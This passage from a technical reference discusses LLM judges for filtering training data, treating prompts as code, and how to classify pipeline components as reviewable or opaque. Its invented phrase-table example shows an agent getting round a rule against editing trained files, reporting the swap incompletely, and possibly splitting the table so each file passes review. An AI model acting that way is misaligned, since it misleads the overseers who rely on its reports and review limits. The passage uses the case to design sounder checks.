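The output parser turns the model's answer into a score or decision. It is usually a few lines of ordinary code, but small mistakes in it can have large effects. If AskLLM's parser counted only lowercase "yes", the document in the example would score 0.55 instead of 0.65. With a model that usually began its answers with a capital letter, nearly every document would score close to zero.

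### The case for treating a prompt as code

A prompt records what its author wanted. The original AskLLM prompt required a good text to be well formatted, contain some usable knowledge and "strictly NOT" include harmful content. In *DataComp-LM*'s version, harmlessness is one of four questions, and a text has to satisfy only most of them. A reviewer who compared the two prompts could see that the written policy had become more lenient and object before anyone ran it, which they couldn't do by comparing the trained parameters in two fastText files.

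Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues (2025), in *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts*, argue that prompts resemble other parts of a software project because they contain developers' intentions and design decisions and change over time. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, wants every prompt in a program to have an owner, a change history, a written specification and tests. Dingler counts the decoding settings and the choice of model as part of the prompt, so changing either needs the same care as changing the wording.

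One of Dingler's examples shows why review is useful. In May 2025, an unreviewed change to the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, put political content into thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing the instructions and requiring review of changes.

Few people manage prompts this carefully. In May 2025, Villamizar and colleagues surveyed 74 software professionals in six countries. Only 11% regularly reused prompts, and 46% never did. More than 85% refined their prompts at least sometimes, and 68% stopped when the output seemed "good enough". The survey is only indirect evidence about judges, since most respondents used prompts for help with their own programming.

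A study of 243 code repositories, cited in *Prompt-with-Me* (Li, Sergeyuk and Izadi, 2025), found that developers documented few of their changes to prompts and that the changes often introduced logical inconsistencies. But these bad habits don't show that prompts can't be reviewed, since people also approve ordinary code without reading it closely.

### Why reading the prompt is not enough

An ordinary program with AskLLM's policy might contain these lines:

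```python
checks = [well_structured(page), informative(page),
          teaches_open_tasks(page), harmless(page)]
keep = sum(checks) >= 3
```

A reviewer can tell that this program will keep a harmful page if the page passes the other three checks. Python's documentation defines what `sum` and `>=` do, and every correct version of Python has to follow it. (The four checks would still need their own review.)

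The prompt appears to set the same rule, but nothing specifies how Mistral must interpret "most". The model might treat harm as decisive, overlook one of the questions or respond mainly to the page's tone. The program reads only the probabilities for a single token, so a reviewer can't tell which question decided the result.

Dingler supports managing prompts as software but accepts that nobody can work out a prompt's behaviour by inspecting it, and so wants developers to test prompts for as long as they use them. Dingler cites a study of 20 professional developers in which even people who had written dozens of prompts could not reliably predict how a model would behave.

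In *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what developers need to know when they change a prompt inside a program. They interviewed 16 developers, watched eight at work and surveyed 50. They identified 50 needs, and the 72 tools they examined left 16 unmet, including four of the most important. They think tools may never fully meet some needs, because models are opaque and can respond differently to the same input.

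Prompts also accumulate wording that nobody can explain. Dingler mentions a stray "IMPORTANT!!!" of unknown origin. A developer can read such a phrase but can't know what deleting it will do without running the judge.

A reviewer can therefore reject a prompt change after reading it, for example because its policy is too lenient on harmful content, but can't safely approve one by reading alone.

### How much verdicts change

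In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. They also varied the prompt, so the results are useful evidence about judges in general.

Ten safety researchers rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them rated each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. From these ratings, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

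The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimate for people is 77%, based on comparing each choice with the scores of researchers who had not discussed those proposals with the person who made it. That estimate could have ranged from 70% to 82% if Baig and colleagues had trimmed the set of pairs differently. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and noted that the models apparently could not search the web. People and models might both do better with more time and resources.

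The standard prompt included the researchers' scoring rubric and asked the model to predict a particular researcher's preference. Baig and colleagues also tried leaving out the rubric, giving examples of past ratings in its place, and keeping the rubric but asking for the model's own opinion. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for five of the models:

| Model | No rubric | Rubric (standard) | Examples, no rubric | Rubric, own opinion |
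|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 54 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 35 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 55 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 46 | 48 | 53 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 60 |

Adding examples to the prompt without a rubric raised Kimi K3's score by 7 points and lowered Opus 5's by 11. A reviewer could not have predicted either result from the wording of the change alone. The prompt also affects which model leads this group. It is Fable 5 with the standard prompt, Kimi K3 with examples, and Opus 5 when the prompt asks for the model's own opinion.

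Many of these differences may be due to chance, because a score based on 92 pairs has a margin of error of about 10 points. The prompts also gave the models different information, so they are not paraphrases of one another.

Swapping the order of the two proposals is a cleaner test because it leaves the information unchanged. The swap shifted the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. If a judge gives proposal A a 60% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when B comes first, it favors whichever proposal comes first. Baig and colleagues averaged the two orders, which would give A a probability of exactly 50% in this example, and they gave half credit for a tie.

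The models also failed to follow the rubric's instruction not to focus on how well each proposal answered its research question. Baig and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons the judges gave. The question appeared to drive 42% of predictions when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when they answered different ones. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, although only 18 pairs shared a question.

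Fable 5 was right about 69% of the other 74 pairs. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about four of the 18 right, far fewer than guessing would get. A reader of the rubric would have expected the judge to set the question aside.

Changing the model's version under the same prompt can change the score too. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 54%, and the next four versions scored 45%, 49%, 55% and 51%. These differences are within the margin of error, and they give no reason to assume that a newer version is a better judge. Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before answering, made a larger difference. Fable 5 scored 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort.

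The code that handles missing answers also affected Fable 5's result, because the model refused to judge some pairs. Baig and colleagues filled each gap with Fable 5's answer for the opposite order or, if that was missing, its answer at lower effort. As a last resort they used Opus 4.8's answer, so a score published under one model's name can include another model's verdicts. The substitutions affected 9 of 184 combinations of pair and prompt.

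Scores for newer models would be comparable with these only if they were obtained with the same prompt, effort setting and handling of refusals. Asking for the model's own opinion raised Opus 5's score by 11 points, so a lower score under a different prompt would not show that newer models are worse judges.

### Judges that change without an edit

When another company hosts the judge model, that company may replace it with a new version under the same name, so the judge can change even if nobody on the team touches it. Dingler recalls a task on which the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was right 84% of the time and the June version only 51%. Some of the code the model wrote also stopped running because the model formatted its answers differently. A parser that expects "yes" as the first word could also fail if a new version began its answers with a greeting.

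Companies often offer dated versions of their models that are meant to stay the same, but eventually retire them. A team that used a retired version as a judge can't rerun it to investigate an old decision or to score new documents consistently with old ones. A team that downloads a model such as Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 can keep the file and check its hash before each run.

Even at a temperature of zero, a fixed model can give different outputs for the same prompt. A server usually processes several requests together, and how many depends on how busy it is. This can change the order in which the server adds numbers, and therefore the rounding, as it does in training. The probabilities normally change very little, but if "yes" and "no" are almost tied, that can be enough to reverse the verdict. A judge that writes out its reasons first is more easily affected, because one different word near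 the start can lead to a different argument and conclusion.

AskLLM's method is less fragile because a small change in the probabilities changes the score only slightly, which matters only for documents near the threshold. With any judge, the team should save each verdict with the exact prompt, settings and model version. The team can then rebuild the dataset from the saved verdicts, even if the judge would no longer give the same ones.

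### Prompts fitted to data

A team can fit a prompt to data, much as it can fit a threshold. *DataComp-LM* tried several prompts, models and text lengths on a small scale and used the combination that worked best, so the wording of the AskLLM prompt is partly the result of a search.

An optimiser automates the search for a better prompt. It runs a prompt on labelled examples and sends the mistakes to a language model, which writes a revised prompt. The optimiser keeps the revision if the score improves, then repeats the process.

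Dingler ran an optimiser on a prompt for sorting customer-support tickets by severity, using eight labelled tickets and a 120-billion-parameter model, gpt-oss-120b. The original prompt sorted six tickets correctly. The winning prompt, which included a severity scale that the model had inferred from the examples, sorted seven correctly. It also contained some of the model's reasoning about how to write the prompt, and one of its guidelines broke off midway. The optimiser accepted this prompt because it checked only the score, not the text.

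Anyone who read that prompt would have noticed the broken guideline, so optimised prompts are worth reading. But the reviewer would also need to know where the prompt came from. The gain was a single ticket, scored on the same eight tickets the optimiser had learned from, which is almost no evidence that the prompt would do better on new tickets.

A person can read optimised wording but, as with a mixture weight found by search, may not know why it beat the alternatives. Its advantage may also disappear when the model changes, and Dingler expects teams to re-optimise their prompts for each new model. Li and colleagues add that optimisers often write ambiguous text that people still have to check.

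Examples in a prompt are also a kind of fitting data. In *TASTE*, models given examples of past ratings often relied on shortcuts, such as judging by which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. A reviewer could read every example without anticipating these shortcuts.

Some files called prompts contain numbers instead of words. In prompt tuning, a training program fits lists of numbers that the model receives before the text, and these numbers need not correspond to any words. An inventory should list such a file as a learned artifact.

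### What to require of a judge

A component includes any model it calls, so a prompted judge is opaque even if its prompt is clear. A team can still use one and let agents propose changes to the prompt, as long as the team tests the whole judge after each change.

The team should first pin the model version, either as a downloaded file with a recorded hash or as a dated version from the host. It should also record the decoding settings and the parser, and treat the judge as new if any of these change.

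The next requirement is a paraphrase test with a tolerance the team sets in advance. Suppose reviewers write five versions of AskLLM's prompt that they agree mean the same thing, including one that lists "no" before "yes". The team runs the original prompt twice on 1,000 documents, and eight decisions differ, so it sets the tolerance at 30. Four of the new versions change between 12 and 25 decisions, but the fifth changes 90. The judge fails the test, and somebody should read those 90 documents to find out what they have in common.

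Passing this test shows only that the judge is stable. A judge that kept every document would pass. The team therefore also needs a human-labelled test set that agents editing the prompt cannot see.

Producing the labels takes care, because a judge can't score well against labels that are mostly noise. In *TASTE*, researchers' choices matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time before discussion. The figure was 68% after discussion, counting only choices made with strong confidence.

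The test set also has to be large enough. Reducing the margin of error from the 10 points in *TASTE* to 5 takes about 400 examples, and reducing it to 3 takes about 1,100. Even then, a small improvement may be due to chance. If a new prompt corrects 30 of the old one's mistakes on 400 examples but makes 20 new ones, accuracy rises by 2.5 points. Two equally good prompts would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

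These tests cost more than tests of ordinary code, which are nearly free to repeat. The paraphrase test in the example takes 7,000 calls to the model, and the team has to repeat it whenever the prompt or model changes. Dingler thinks this recurring cost is one reason teams test prompts too little.

A judge that passes every test may still exclude documents on a rare subject. If one document in 100,000 concerns that subject, a random test set of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. The team also won't know how the judge will treat a document unlike any it has tested, or which of AskLLM's four questions mattered most for a particular document. The team could ask the judge to explain its verdict, but the same model would generate the explanation, which may not describe how it reached the verdict.

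## A procedure for classifying a component

None of the five criteria can classify every component, but each gives reviewers a useful question to ask at the right point. The order below is this reference's proposal and does not come from any standard. It starts with the questions that take little time or compute and ends with the removal test, which can take more than a thousand GPU hours.

1. Write down who has to be able to foresee what, and how long they have. For a text filter, this might be "the person who approves a change can tell within an hour whether it would exclude a subject".
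2. List the stored values and model calls, using the component's inventory entry. A component with neither can skip the rebuild.
3. Give a reviewer some unseen inputs. Within the time limit, the reviewer predicts the outputs and points to the line or value that decides each one.
4. Ask for the reason behind each value, or behind a random sample if there are too many.
5. Rebuild the stored values from the recorded source and data, and compare the result with the file in use.
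6. Remove the component, or put a written rule in its place, and measure what the pipeline loses.

The purpose comes first because it can change the answer. Reading a written veto is enough for someone who only has to keep out banned sites, but not for someone who has to know which subjects an opaque classifier will leave in. The Federal Reserve's guidance on bank models also starts from a clear statement of purpose. Under that guidance, a bank can limit its work on a minor model to identifying it, monitoring it and watching for conditions that would make it important. A pipeline team could treat minor components the same way, but the number of documents affected isn't enough to judge importance, since a filter that excludes a rare subject affects very few.

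The reviewer who makes the predictions should not have written the component. The bank guidance calls for "effective challenge" from experts who are independent and have enough standing to get changes made. The number of inputs also matters, because a reviewer who gets 20 out of 20 right could still be wrong about as many as 14% of similar documents, at 95% confidence. With 100 documents and no mistakes, that limit falls to 3%.

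### Four outcomes

| Can the reviewer predict the output? | Is there a reason for the values? | Does a rebuild match? | Outcome | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes, or nothing to rebuild | Reviewable | Approve changes by reading them, with the usual software tests |
| Yes | No | Either | Legible but unexplained | Approve a new value only with evidence for it, such as the search log |
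| No | Either | Yes | Opaque but reproducible | Let agents propose changes to the training script or data, then rebuild the file and test its behaviour |
| No | Either | No | Opaque | Fix the version, and test the whole component again after any change |

If a reviewer can predict the output but the rebuild doesn't match, the recorded origin is wrong or incomplete. The team should correct the record before accepting any reason that depends on it. A prompted judge usually falls in the last row, because few teams could rebuild its language model.

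The removal test doesn't affect the label, only the decision whether to keep the component.

### A table of 5,000 phrases

Suppose a team lets agents edit code but not trained files. An agent deletes the pipeline's fastText filter, adds the Python file below and reports that it has replaced a trained model with code. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

```python
SCORES = {
    "for example": 0.41,
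    "crop rotation": -0.20,
    "of the river": -0.05,
    # 4,997 more phrases
}

def keep(text):
    found = [SCORES[p] for p in phrases(text) if p in SCORES]
    return len(found) > 0 and sum(found) / len(found) >= 0.03
```

The helper function `phrases` lists every sequence of one to three words in a document. A rule based on file type would accept the change, because the file is Python source that anyone can open.

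The procedure instead classifies the filter's score table as a learned artifact. The purpose set in step 1 is to tell within an hour whether the filter would exclude a subject. The inventory entry lists 5,000 scores, a threshold and no model calls. The agent didn't mention in its description where the scores came from, but its log shows that it fitted them to the old filter's decisions on 200,000 documents. The old filter was also a learned artifact.

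For the prediction test, the reviewer may search the file but not run it, since running it would be a behavioural test. A typical document contains 150 of the listed phrases, so 20 documents require 3,000 look-ups, which would take more than four hours at five seconds each. The reviewer has one hour, so they rely on the strongest scores and get 14 documents right. A colleague who has never opened the file gets 13 right by guessing that the filter prefers well-written pages, so reading the file has made almost no difference.

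That result would not be surprising. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, a 2021 study of model explanations, people tried to predict the output of text classifiers, including a linear one that gives each word a score. They could edit texts during training and watch the predictions change, but they still did only slightly better than guessing, and explanations didn't help.

The reviewer then asks why 20 randomly chosen phrases have the scores they do. The agent's only answer is that these scores best matched the old filter. When the reviewer groups the phrases by subject, 90 farming terms turn out to have scores near −0.20, probably because the old filter's examples of good text contained little about farming. Together, such terms can exclude a page. Take an article with 120 general phrases that average 0.06 and 30 farming terms at −0.20:

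(120 × 0.06 − 30 × 0.20) / 150 = 0.008

The filter drops this article, although the general phrases alone would have passed easily.

The agent saved its fitting script and the 200,000 decisions, and a second run produces an identical table. The team has to keep those decisions even though the old filter is gone, because they are now part of the table's source. Finally, the team trains models without the table. Their average benchmark score falls from 40.0 to 38.1 with no filter and to 38.9 with the best written rule. The team had agreed to accept a loss of up to half a point, and both losses are larger, so it keeps the table.

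The table is opaque, like the old filter, but unlike the filter, it is reproducible. Agents may propose changes to the fitting script or the documents, but not to individual scores. The next behavioural test should include farming pages.

If any one listed phrase were enough to drop a page, a reviewer could read the table but not see why each phrase was in it. The agent could make the filter reviewable by cutting the list to a few dozen phrases, such as "click here to unsubscribe", and stating a reason for each.

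### Learned behaviour stored as code

The phrase table is one of several ways to put learned behaviour into a source file, so a rule about trained files should apply to fitted values wherever they are. OpenAI applied a similar rule in a 2026 competition to train the best small language model. According to *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the 16 MB limit covered both the weights and the training code, so entrants couldn't get around it by moving numbers from one to the other.

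A lookup table that marks each website "keep" or "drop" is much easier to review than the phrase table. If the labels came from a classifier, reviewers can read the table but can't tell from it why each website got its label, as with a keyword list taken from a classifier.

PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, contains a good example of a generated if-else tree. According to the instructions for PyTorch's *AutoHeuristic*, developers run benchmarks, fit a decision tree to the results, and convert the tree into code that ships with the compiler. One such tree, included in full in PyTorch's *test_mixed_mm.py*, chooses among 22 options for a type of matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's A100 chip. A reader follows at most five conditions to reach an answer, but one of them compares a value with 7.956453561782837, and nobody could give a reason for that number beyond the benchmark results.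 Two of the tree's conditions have no effect, because both branches of each return the same thing.

This tree is legible but unexplained, so PyTorch's developers use a comment at the top of the file to warn people not to modify it by hand and to point them to the steps for regenerating it. The automated rebuild test downloads the benchmark data, generates the file again and compares it with the expected text.

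#### Programs extracted from networks

Researchers have also tried to turn whole neural networks into programs. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced a method called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a memory forward:

1. Train the smallest network that does a task perfectly.
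2. Simplify its weights without changing what it does.
3. Check whether its memory takes only a limited set of states that correspond to bits or whole numbers.
4. Search for short formulas that connect those states, and write them out in Python.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, or 52%. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote programs directly from examples, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo missed. The 52% is a generous estimate of how often networks can be converted into code, because Michaud and colleagues left out any task their networks couldn't learn perfectly. Most tasks were also simple, such as adding the last two numbers in a list. MIPS failed when the memory states were too noisy to read or the network stored information as continuous values instead of whole numbers.

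Even a correct extracted program may not be reviewable. When the task was to add the last five numbers, MIPS without its simplifying step produced a program that starts with values such as 198, −11 and 483 and updates them with lines like `next_d = -b+e-x+472`. The simplified program stores the last five numbers and adds them. A patient reviewer could work out the output of either program, but could see the purpose of every line only in the simplified one.

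Michaud and colleagues also used the verification tool Dafny to prove that their extracted program for adding binary numbers is correct for every input. A proof is much stronger evidence than a prediction test on 20 examples. But it requires an exact definition of the right answer, and nobody has exactly defined what makes a web page good training text.

Later work extends the idea to transformers:

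- Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, designed a special transformer that is easy to convert. Its programs matched MIPS on all but one of the tasks they compared that MIPS had solved, and also handled five tasks with continuous values. The raw code was full of unexplained coefficients until algebra software simplified it.
- Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, converted small transformers of a standard design. They succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks, and 9 of 14 formal languages, where the network could handle longer inputs than it had trained on. They failed whenever the network couldn't do this. One program shrank from 16,201,616 lines to three.
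- Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, wrote programs to stand in for attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which other words it draws on. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average.

Many of these programs only approximate the network. Huang and colleagues counted a conversion as successful if the program matched the network on at least 90% of inputs. The team should therefore classify the version that the pipeline runs. If the pipeline still runs the network and the program only describes it, the network is still opaque, and the two may differ on the inputs that matter.

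File type can also make a component look less readable than it is. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout, without training it. About 96% of the weights were zero. Two AI models independently translated the weights into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. A reviewer could read the Python and treat the weight file as its compiled form.

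That worked because Breakout has a short written strategy: work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there. When Goworek and colleagues asked for a network that reads handwritten digits, Astra's attempts averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 82% for matching each image to the average picture of each digit. Judging the quality of text is probably closer to reading digits than to playing Breakout, so a team shouldn't expect its text filter to turn into a short program.

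### How the procedure goes wrong

A reviewer can do well on the prediction test without understanding the component. In the 2023 study *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, people predicted a model's verdicts quite accurately before seeing any explanation of it. The sign of this problem is that someone who hasn't opened the file scores about as well as the reviewer, which is why the phrase-table test included such a person.

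If the test documents come from the examples in the agent's pull request, the reviewer may also just remember the answers, and the score will drop on new documents. *Evaluating Explainable AI*, a 2020 paper on tests of this kind, kept the test inputs separate from the ones it had explained, and asked people about edited versions of texts. A team could delete a paragraph from a page and ask the reviewer whether the filter would still keep the page. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a 2026 experiment, is a useful template because it set its measure of success in advance, gave each person 20 test cases and hid the model's answers.

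Reviewers may also approve components whose output they can't predict. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, a 2026 study of developers' comments, developers described approving AI-written code faster because it looked professional, and having no author to ask about its purpose. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. A "reviewable" label with no written predictions of the component's output is a warning sign.

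A team can prevent this by requiring a few predictions with each approval and naming the person who gave the reasons. Reviewers in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a 2026 survey of 239 practitioners, similarly wanted credible validation and an accountable human for AI-written changes. If changes arrive too fast for this, as they did in OpenAI's competition, the team should treat the untested ones as opaque until someone tests them.

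Splitting a component can make each part look simple. An agent could divide the phrase table into 50 files of 100 phrases, each with a function that returns a subtotal. If a reviewer needed ten minutes per file, every file would pass a one-hour limit, but reviewing them all would take more than eight hours. The limit therefore has to cover the whole decision. A reviewer who has checked a word counter can then rely on its one-line description, but a list of 100 fitted scores has no description shorter than the list. The Federal Reserve similarly advises banks to assess risk across connected models as well as in each one.

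A label can also become outdated when its component changes. For example, one person may approve a component and another may retrain it a month later, but the old label stays in the inventory. To catch this, the team can store the file's hash beside the label and have a script withdraw the label when the file's current hash no longer matches the stored one.

### When to classify a component again

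A matching hash isn't enough if something around the file has changed. The team should repeat the procedure when:

- someone retrains or refits the component, unless the new file is identical to the old one;
- a library, tokenizer or model that it uses changes version;
- it starts to receive different inputs, for example because someone has relaxed an earlier filter or added a language;
- it moves to hardware that its values weren't fitted for;
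- someone uses its output for a new purpose;
- monitoring shows results outside the expected range;
- the people who could explain its values leave the team.

Hardware matters for components like PyTorch's tree, which applies only to A100 chips. The instructions in Android's copy of the PyTorch code include a script that collects new benchmark data and generates a tree for another chip. A new purpose matters because a label records what one group needed to predict. If a team starts using a quality filter's scores to choose documents for a medical model, it will have new questions about the same file.

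Under the bank guidance, a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, as long as it pays closer attention to the model's limitations and considers restricting its use. A pipeline team can do the same with an urgent change if it labels the component opaque until validation is complete.

### If the team needs a yes or no

The procedure has four outcomes, but a permissions file needs two, because an agent either can edit a file or can't. The simplest solution is to count only "reviewable" components as code and everything else, including anything untested, as not code.

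The drawback of this strict version is that most of the numeric settings in autoresearch's training script would have to move to a file that the agent can't edit. A team that wants agents to keep tuning these settings can instead use the label to decide whether an agent may propose changes to the file. Agents could then propose changes to both reviewable components and legible but unexplained ones, with an automatic check that rejects any new value submitted without evidence.

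The team should write down which question its label answers, because a reviewer who sees "yes" might otherwise assume that reading the change is enough. The phrase table gets a "no" for either question. Its fitting script has its own inventory entry, so an agent may still be able to edit the script.
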